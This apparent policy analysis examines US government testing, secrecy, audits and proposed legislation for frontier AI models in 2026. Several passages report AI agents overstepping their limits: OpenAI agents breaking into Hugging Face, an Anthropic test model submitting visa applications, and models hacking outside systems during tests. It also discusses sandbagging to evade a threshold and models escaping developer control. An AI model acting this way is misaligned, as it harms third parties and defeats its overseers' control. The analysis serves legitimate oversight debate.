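OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was the company's first to reach its "critical" cyber threshold, meaning it could potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety testing when it realised the model might reach that level, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

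OpenAI also wanted stronger safeguards after its agents broke into the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. It added monitoring and further isolated its training environments, though some critics considered the monitoring inadequate. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI submitted Astra to the US government for review before release.

On September 3 OpenAI gave Astra to business users in the Daybreak programme and planned to give paying ChatGPT customers access within days. Both versions blocked the most advanced hacking abilities. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the government had asked for no changes (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

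So officials seem to have treated the more capable model more leniently than GPT-5.6. By September OpenAI knew what reviewers had objected to in June, so it may have anticipated their concerns. The administration had also finished its testing framework in August, and the government had more time to repair its own systems. Brockman's remark does not show which of these factors mattered, or how closely officials examined the model.

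Later that month, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). Too little is public about federal review of two other autumn models, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4, to tell whether officials influenced the timing of their releases.

### The argument that this is de facto licensing

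Critics say that the United States now has a de facto licensing system for frontier models, in which companies need approval before release even though Congress never passed a law requiring it. Transformer made this argument within days of the June 12 letter. It objected that the government had acted after the release and on the basis of a report from Amazon, without a formal test or an agreed threshold for what was too dangerous.

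The Center for American Progress argues that the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It says these steps together amount to a licence, though no single one does. In its view, officials don't need to order a company to cooperate, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that the government does not approve AI releases, that companies can decline testing, and that decisions about when and how widely to release a model "rest entirely with the companies". The official referred reporters to EO 14409, in which Trump disclaimed any mandatory licence.

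The two positions can be compared with what happened to each model.

| Model | What the government did | Who controlled timing and scope |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Required a licence for foreign access three days after release; withdrew the requirement 18 days later | The government, from June 12 to June 30 |
| Mythos 5 | Imposed the same requirement; exempted chosen partners on June 26 | The government until June 30; shared in practice afterwards |
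| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview; approved customers and then the general release | OpenAI in law; largely the government in practice |
| GPT-6 Astra | Reviewed the model before release; asked for no changes, according to Brockman | Mainly OpenAI, on the public evidence |

The White House's claim that decisions rest "entirely" with companies is wrong about Fable 5. Anthropic had chosen its release date and its customers, and Lutnick overrode both choices with a binding legal order. The administration could correctly reply that he used export-control law rather than EO 14409, and that the disclaimer covers only one section of that order, but neither point shows that the decisions were entirely Anthropic's. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable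 5 and Mythos 5*.

The release of Mythos 5 shows that the government can influence access to a model even after a legal requirement ends. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, but in early July only a narrow set of American organisations could use the model, and Anthropic was still coordinating with officials about adding more partners. Anthropic may have wanted a narrow release anyway, since it had voluntarily restricted the earlier Mythos Preview. But it said it was working to restore access for the wider group of Glasswing partners, including foreign ones.

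The GPT-5.6 case is less clear-cut, because the government's request was voluntary only in a narrow sense. OpenAI could legally have gone ahead with its planned open launch, but it had learned two weeks earlier that the government could shut down a model within hours. In his July testimony, Kessler warned that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model if its developer skips the procedure in Trump's order, and said that companies now know this, according to S&P Global.

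"Licensing" still overstates how organised the system is. A company that needs a drug licence knows where to apply, what evidence to submit and what approval allows it to do. Anthropic released Fable 5 without formal approval, and it could not have learned from any published rule that Amazon's finding was disqualifying. The system also leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones. On the day CNBC published its report, Moonshot launched Kimi K3, and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. Sacks had supported the action against Anthropic a month earlier.

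It is more accurate to say that the government has an informal veto over closed American models. Developers of the most capable ones now have a strong reason to seek its agreement before they launch. OpenAI submitted Astra and officials did not block it, which fits both this description and the White House's account of a voluntary review, so the case does little to show which is right.

An export control may be less effective at halting a model next time. It stopped Fable for everyone because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, according to HSF Kramer, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommends that other companies consider whether they need similar checks. A developer with such checks could keep serving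 Americans under the same kind of letter. Export rules also generally exclude technology and software that a company has already published, so they would do little to restrict a model whose weights are public.

Critics also fear that officials will use the veto to help allies and punish opponents. The Center for American Progress points out that, without public rules, an administration could give its own party's national committee early access to a model and leave out the other party's. The Pentagon had been in a legal fight with Anthropic for months before the June letter. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was discussing a possible government stake in the company. If the government took a stake, it would profit from OpenAI's success while being able to delay its competitors' releases.

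Officials were harsher with Anthropic than with OpenAI, but this is not yet good evidence of favouritism. They also restricted OpenAI, which agreed to a limited launch before releasing its model, while Anthropic had already released its own. The harsher treatment could reflect this difference in timing, the dispute with the Pentagon, or both. Without written criteria or published reasons, neither company can show that the government would have treated its rival the same way.

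## Who checks the tests: secrecy, outside assessors and company auditors

Officials have written rules for the federal testing framework, but the public can't read them. The White House finished the framework by its August 1 deadline. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official confirmed this two days later but gave no details. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, when CBS News reported on it again, and on October 13, when Conner listed who has access to it as an open question.

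### What is secret and what has come out

Constantin (2026) points out in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the government has classified the cyber benchmark and its threshold but not the framework itself. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, so three of the largest developers had a chance to influence rules that smaller ones may not have seen.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued to get it. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages of records, which the group shared with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

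As long as the framework stays unclassified, the government can't withhold it under the act's exemption for classified records. Another exemption protects drafts and internal advice, but in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975) the Supreme Court held that it does not cover policies an agency has adopted. The government may still refuse on other grounds, such as protecting companies' confidential information, and the act does not apply to some White House offices.

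About a week after Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal, citing several unnamed people, reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported, in a story carried by ABC News, that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

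That description is too broad. CAISI published assessments of three Chinese models between July and September, one of which included scores for American models for comparison. On November 24 NIST released CAISI's draft guide to measuring uplift. If the Journal was right, the instruction seems to have applied mainly to separate reports on American models. CAISI last published a report on a pre-release test of an American model in December 2024, so the instruction would have confirmed what CAISI was already doing.

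### Whether the secrecy is justified

The security argument for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. Developers could train on them if they were public, and some may draw on flaws in real systems that only the NSA knows about. Secrecy is also reasonable for the threshold. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to do slightly worse on the tested skills to avoid designation, and a foreign intelligence service might work out from it which kinds of attack worry the NSA most.

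Test results need protection for a while. If a report shows that a new model can break into a common type of server, attackers learn which model to get and what to target, and the people who run those servers may need weeks to repair them. Secrecy matters less as they finish the repairs, and it achieves less when others publish similar results. Anthropic described Mythos Preview's hacking ability in detail in April, and the UK AI Security Institute published its own scores. Withholding CAISI's scores for the same model would hide little from attackers, but it would stop everyone else from judging how well CAISI tests.

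Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, argues for benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". Jake Taylor set up CAISI at NIST, according to the article's biographical note, and now runs an AI company. He describes tests last summer in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta hacked other organisations' systems. He contrasts these with mathematical results that an OpenAI system produced the same summer, which came with proofs that others could check independently. Taylor wants AI testing to become more open to this kind of checking.

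The comparison with proofs is imperfect, because a proof is either valid or invalid, while a hacking score depends on how testers elicit the model's abilities. A fully public benchmark would also soon leak into training data. But testers can publish a great deal without publishing the questions, as Scale AI did with DualChem.

The Associated Press compares CAISI with the highway safety agency, which runs cars into walls and publishes the data. Unlike crash data, details of a successful network attack could help an attacker. The comparison works better for a test's basic facts, such as its date, sample size and general result.

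The case for hiding the procedure is weak. Officials may classify information only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and they have not classified the framework. Developers need to know how long a decision takes, what evidence counts and whether they can contest the outcome, and disclosing those details seems unlikely to help anyone attack a network.

The government could let outsiders partly check the secret threshold. In April Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of flaws it could not yet describe. The NSA could similarly publish a hash of the written threshold, after adding random text so nobody could guess the contents. If it later declassified the threshold, outsiders could confirm that officials had not changed it to suit a particular company.

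### The NSA director's double role

The NSA helps write the threshold, and its director decides which models are above it. In an article for the Federation of American Scientists, Mingyan Liu objects that this arrangement has "no outside validation", which weakens the framework's credibility.

Suppose the threshold depended mostly on how many software flaws a model can find, and little on whether it can write working exploits. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models mainly at writing exploits, so the test could miss the more dangerous ability. The agency that helped make the mistake would then apply the same faulty test to every new model, and no outside expert would see enough to notice.

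The lack of any outside check on the NSA is a bigger problem than its double role of setting the standard and applying it. Many agencies do both. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, writes safety rules for aircraft and certifies that new designs meet them. But it publishes its rules and invites comments on them, and a manufacturer can challenge its decisions in court. Developers can't read the NSA's threshold, and the order gives them no right to sue.

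The three officials whom the director must consult might catch an error, but they all serve the same president, and the director does not need their agreement.

The NSA also has a use for the models it judges. In August it was studying whether Mythos could find weaknesses in foreign networks. Designating a model leads to a request for early access, so the agency would have a reason to set the threshold low if it wanted more models, or high if it lacked the staff to test them. Outsiders can't tell whether either motive has affected the threshold.

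### Federally funded research centres as assessors

Liu proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research and development centres, private organisations that do long-term technical work for the government under contract. Candidates include MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses. All have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have relationships with the agencies that run the classified test.

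The research centres would act as third-party assessors between developers and the agencies, which would still make the final decision. Liu models this on FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud computing services, in which an outside assessor examines a service before the government authorises it. Cloud companies usually pay their own assessors, whereas the research centres don't depend on developers for money and their contracts restrict outside work.

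An extra assessor would take time and money. Liu considers the cost manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts, secure facilities and technical staff. Liu is probably right about the buildings, but specialists who can test a frontier model are scarce, and Trump's order provided no new money. The schedule is also tight. If an assessor took ten days and the director waited for the result before designating a model, the developer would have to start ten days earlier or delay its launch.

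The centres are more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, so that centre would be a poor choice to check the NSA director's work. The other three have Pentagon sponsors, and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories are also federally funded research centres but answer to a different department, so they would be a better choice if they could spare the staff.

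Liu's other proposal is that NIST consult the directors of the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing trusted partners based on what an organisation does. One criterion might cover companies that run a regional power grid and can keep a model secure. A bank or hospital could then see whether it qualifies, and a rejected company could compare itself with those that were accepted. Publishing the criteria would cost little, although more organisations would probably apply and officials would have to vet them. The government could publish them soon, without waiting for an agreement on assessors.

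### The accord of September 29

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, have signed a White House accord that relies on companies to check themselves and to hire outsiders to check them too. Trump published the two-page document on Truth Social as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Some accounts call it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

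Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, though Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but have announced no testing agreement with CAISI. Only OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are publicly known to have accepted both the accord and a testing agreement.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) details the accord's four commitments. The accord originally had no dates. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with administration officials on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

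| Commitment | What it involves | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) in training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways | Roadmap and timeline by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
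| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing an audit |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors; make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

Large banks divide responsibility for risk in a similar way, among business units, internal checkers, outside auditors and directors. The accord covers training as well as deployment. The intrusions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed happened during testing, so an audit limited to products on sale could have missed them.

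The auditors may have little to do at first, because one who starts in early January could find a roadmap but no minimum standards to check against. The board committees are due to meet by the same day that the standards are due. The companies promised only to "aim" for that date, in the White House wording quoted by The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A committee could therefore hold its first review without an audit report.

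A more lasting weakness is that the companies write the standards. An auditor can truthfully report that a company's controls work as designed even if the design is poor. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards and best practices. This could lead the company with the weakest standards to improve them, or the group could settle for whatever that company will accept.

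The internal team will need enough authority to slow a launch. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites New York Times reporting that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. Letting the team report directly to an independent board committee could help in a case like that, because staff could bypass executives who wanted to move faster.

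Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path to a self-regulation standard but says it leaves questions unanswered. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing. According to Duball, he also argued that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent counts against that argument, because its testers showed OpenAI that two flaws were more serious than the company's engineers had thought.

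### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is now responsible for following up on the accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. This started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle the rapid development of AI. Counted from that day, it ends on February 12, 2027.

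At the same meeting, the task force commissioned a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers. It will cover three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". The third could help address a gap in federal testing, since no agency has a clear mandate to test whether a model might escape its developer's control. Participants did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

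Clayton runs a working group on the accord with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In early November the Associated Press noted that the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. The December deadlines are a partial answer. But the companies promised to announce only their roadmaps, so outsiders may never learn whether each one formed its team and hired an auditor on time. The task force's 120 days run out 12 days after the last deadline, so it can consider whether companies met the dates, but probably not what their auditors find.

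Michael's task is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders told companies that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated, but they have no new rule for punishing either. Anthropic has more to lose than the other companies because it promised to report malicious activity as part of the deal that ended export controls on Fable 5.

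People report problems more readily when they don't expect to be punished for it. American pilots send confidential reports of safety incidents to NASA, which has no power over their licences. The FAA does, but it generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Michael's position makes a similar separation difficult because he works for the Pentagon, which has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. A company in such a dispute may hesitate to send the department a list of its failures.

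### Questions to ask about any audit or test

A company may soon announce that it has passed an audit or that the government has tested its model. Before relying on such a statement, a customer or investor should find out who paid for the check, who chose the assessor, what the assessor could examine, who saw the result and what would have happened after a failure. The table gives the publicly available answers for the accord and for the framework under EO 14409.

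| Question | The accord | The federal framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Presumably each company, since it hires the auditor | The government, from existing budgets; a developer may supply computing power and staff |
| Who chooses the assessor? | The company | The president, who assigned the work to federal agencies in the order |
| What access does the assessor have? | No published terms | Up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners receive it |
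| Who sees the result? | The board committee; no commitment to publish | Federal agencies; others only "as appropriate" |
| What follows a failure? | The board committee must see that the company fixes the problem | No power under the framework to block a release |

An auditor chosen and paid by its client has a reason to please that client if it wants more work. In 2000, the year before the energy company Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned more from it in consulting fees than in audit fees. Congress responded in 2002 with a law that makes independent directors responsible for hiring a listed company's auditor. The law also bars auditors from selling many other services to the same client, and it created a board to inspect audit firms. The accord includes a committee of independent directors, but nothing published about the accord indicates that the committee chooses the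 auditor or that the auditor's other business with the company is limited.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. That is overstated, since CAISI and its British counterpart also run tests, but the criticism fits the accord well. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators and help fund them. If developers paid into a common fund and the clearinghouse assigned the evaluators, evaluators could not expect to win repeat business by being lenient. Some bills in Congress would instead have the government recognize private verifiers.

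Government funding avoids this conflict but leaves room for political ones. Cairncross helps run the working group on the accord, advises on the NSA's designations and may oversee senior CAISI officials. A developer in a dispute with his office might doubt that any of these checks was independent of the others.

An auditor's access determines what they can discover. An auditor who only reads company policies and interviews staff can confirm that a monitoring system exists, but not that it works. To test the system, the auditor could run an agent that misbehaves on purpose and see whether the system raises an alarm. An auditor also needs to see models in training and internal use, and to choose some of the tests without telling the company beforehand. Similarly, what a federal test can discover depends on which version of the model the agency received and whether its safeguards were on.

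A full audit report may describe weaknesses that an attacker could use, so a company has good reason to keep parts of it private. The company can still publish the auditor's name, the dates, the systems covered and whether the auditor found serious problems. A hospital or bank that plans to depend on the model could ask to read more under a confidentiality agreement.

The consequences of failure are the least certain part of both arrangements. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported in June that the federal framework does not let officials approve or block a launch, but a week later officials used export controls to take Fable 5 off the market. The administration announced no enforcement mechanism for the accord. Duball points out that when Trump listed agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department,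 the FBI and the CIA but not the Federal Trade Commission.

That commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it would be the natural agency to pursue one that advertised an audit it never had. Investors could also sue a listed company for fraud if it misled them about its safety checks, and Anthropic has issued a prospectus for its first public share sale. But these laws cover only deception, so a company that openly admitted it had missed a deadline or failed an audit would not break them by doing so.

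## What the bills in Congress would require

No federal law requires developers to submit frontier models for testing, but several proposals in Congress would. The most developed are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ over who would do the testing and whether developers would need approval before release.

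### Earlier proposals

A group of senators proposed the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill expired when the previous Congress ended in January 2025.

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part, and the department could demand their code, training data and weights. A developer that released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

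The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which Congress has not passed, would not require models to pass its tests, so a developer that cooperated could release its model whatever the results. The department would use the results to propose a permanent system of oversight to Congress within about a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods, though he did not endorse this bill.

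On June 4, 2026, two days after Trump signed EO 14409, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the draft would have written CAISI into law, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. It would also have authorised $100 million a year for the centre, about nine times its 2026 budget, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. For frontier models, the draft relied on private audits and gave no agency the power to block a release, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*.

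The draft would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry, civil society and labour groups all had reasons to oppose it. Its sponsors never introduced the whole draft, but in July they turned the part on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act. Two narrower bills, Obernolte's H.R. 9363 and Senator Todd Young's S. 3952, would give CAISI a basis in statute. Young's bill would also have the centre develop voluntary testing standards for companies.

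### The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July

Three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were behind the break-in at Hugging Face.

The bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. It places developers in three tiers, and developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it. The table is based on the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

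| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a covered model | Publish a transparency report when releasing a model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register with the government; undergo an outside audit every year |
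| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Hire an independent verification organisation |

A developer has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to enter a higher tier. A start-up that had raised $12 billion and spent all of it on training, but had no revenue, would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a safety framework or an auditor. The regulator could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so developers that learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power would fall outside the law.

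When the transparency report is due depends on how the bill defines "deploy". Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, unless the purpose is mainly evaluation. A developer could therefore send a model to CAISI without publishing the report. Giving the model to a bank as a trusted partner would count as deployment, because the bank would use it to defend its own systems. In the earlier worked example, the report would be due by March 31, when the partners get the model, rather than at the public release on May 12.

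The Commerce Secretary would appoint a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security as the regulator. This official would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for the safety frameworks. Large developers would have a year from the bill's enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor, or 90 days from entering the tier if that came later. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day. Trahan's summary of the bill describes no funding for the new office.

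The safety frameworks cover catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways: by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. Each developer would set its own thresholds for when a model is that dangerous, within the minimum requirements.

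### Independent verification organisations

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to check a developer's safety work. Using IVOs lets Congress require outside checks without first building a large federal testing agency. Obernolte and Trahan had already included them in their June draft, according to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft) Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

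Under the July bill, an applicant for a licence would submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would get developers to fix problems, and its staff's qualifications. The Under Secretary would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Once hired by a very large developer, an IVO would continually assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and protections. It could see unredacted records at any time. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary.

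An IVO's assessment would be broader than a model test in some ways. It could find that a company ignores internal warnings, which CAISI would be unlikely to learn from testing a model for two weeks. But it would be weaker in other ways, because the bill does not require the IVO to finish an assessment before a release, and the sponsors' summary gives CAISI no role.

The standard is also unusual. An IVO would have to judge whether a company's protections are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of each. None of the tests that federal agencies now run measures benefits. If an IVO estimated that a model had a 1% chance of causing a $20 billion disaster and would otherwise bring $5 billion in benefits, the expected loss would be $200 million, and the model would easily pass on a simple calculation. Many people would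 still not want anyone to run that risk. The bill doesn't prescribe a formula, so an IVO could give more weight to the worst outcomes, but then two IVOs could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

The sponsors tried to address the conflict of interest that arises when a company hires its own examiner. IVOs would have to disclose their sources of funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether they were still independent. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate protections, unless the IVO could show that it had reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and been ignored. An IVO would therefore have good reason to put weaknesses in writing, even if its client would prefer it not to. The incentive is weaker for rare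 disasters, because a lenient IVO could collect fees for years before anything went wrong.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill with a similar mechanism, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The legal concern is plausible, since the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's own models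 in June without showing a risk that serious. Such a limit would benefit Anthropic and any other developer that officials treated unfairly.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The July bill would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that is present or impending. The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting 45 days, on a preliminary finding. A final order would need a full written finding and would expire after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one.

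The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to wait. It could request a fast hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. Congress would receive a copy of every order.

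The FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would give developers much more protection than Anthropic had in June, when it could not get ordinary judicial review of Lutnick's letter about Fable 5. Officials might still be able to avoid the limit by using export controls and giving a different reason, such as the foreign military intelligence risk that Lutnick cited.

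The threshold for an emergency order is much higher than for a report. OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in, because losing control of a model is a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the sponsors shortened the reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours. The break-in did not kill anyone or cause $1 billion in damage, so to stop OpenAI from running similar agents, the Secretary would have had to find that harm on that scale was impending.

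### Trahan's revision

Trahan has since revised the bill. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revision keeps IVOs and the power to block dangerous models, and contains no binding federal safety standards.

The clearest change in the revision is that it leaves stronger state laws in place. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own requirements on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. Its sponsors were targeting frontier safety laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Some supporters wanted those laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. They had a practical reason, since large developers would not have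 needed a federal safety framework until a year after enactment.

### The MONITOR Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organizations (IVOs) would do the checking. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors within the AI companies" and argued that only legislation could make every company accept them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

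Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. This is partly right, but the Act would make waiting for approval a legal requirement, whereas OpenAI could legally have refused to wait for approval of GPT-5.6. The requirement would also apply to a developer that felt strong enough to ignore the White House, and it would give applicants a defined procedure to follow. However, the government would face the First Amendment problems that come with any rule requiring permission to release a model.

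### The SAFE AI Act

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19. They released a discussion draft on December 2, Targeted News Service reported. It is the only current version with sponsors from both parties.

Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also have to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) proposes civil penalties for violations and due process for companies.

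The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face could probably have used such a rule to seek compensation from OpenAI for the July break-in, even though nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to attack it. No current federal testing arrangement gives victims of a model's actions a right to compensation.

CAISI would also gain a power that no other bill includes. It could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to developing frontier models, and keep humans meaningfully involved. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, in which models design their successors without human direction. To enforce a limit on growth, CAISI would need a reliable way to measure it. The ability scores it uses to compare Chinese and American models could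 be a starting point. But a score stops rising once a model has solved nearly every task in the test, so a company could appear to comply only because the test had become too easy.

A milder bill, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have CAISI track how well AI systems do AI research. Its sponsors present it as a response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, according to the office of Rep. George Whitesides.

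The Secretary's emergency powers under the SAFE AI Act would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect after 18 months. If the bill became law on June 30, 2027, evaluators might not start work until the end of 2028. The British tests of Mythos Preview showed that AI models' hacking ability has changed a great deal in less than 18 months.

### How the main proposals differ

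| Proposal | Who checks models | What a developer needs before release | Who can stop a model | Effect on stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | IVOs, for very large developers | A transparency report, but no approval | Commerce Secretary, by temporary emergency order | Blocks them on transparency, audits and incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | IVOs | No approval | The government, if the model is dangerous | Leaves them in place |
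| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Approval | The government, by refusing approval | Leaves them in place |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies | A test against federal standards, also required before internal use | Commerce Secretary | Leaves them in place |

#### Government evaluators or private verifiers

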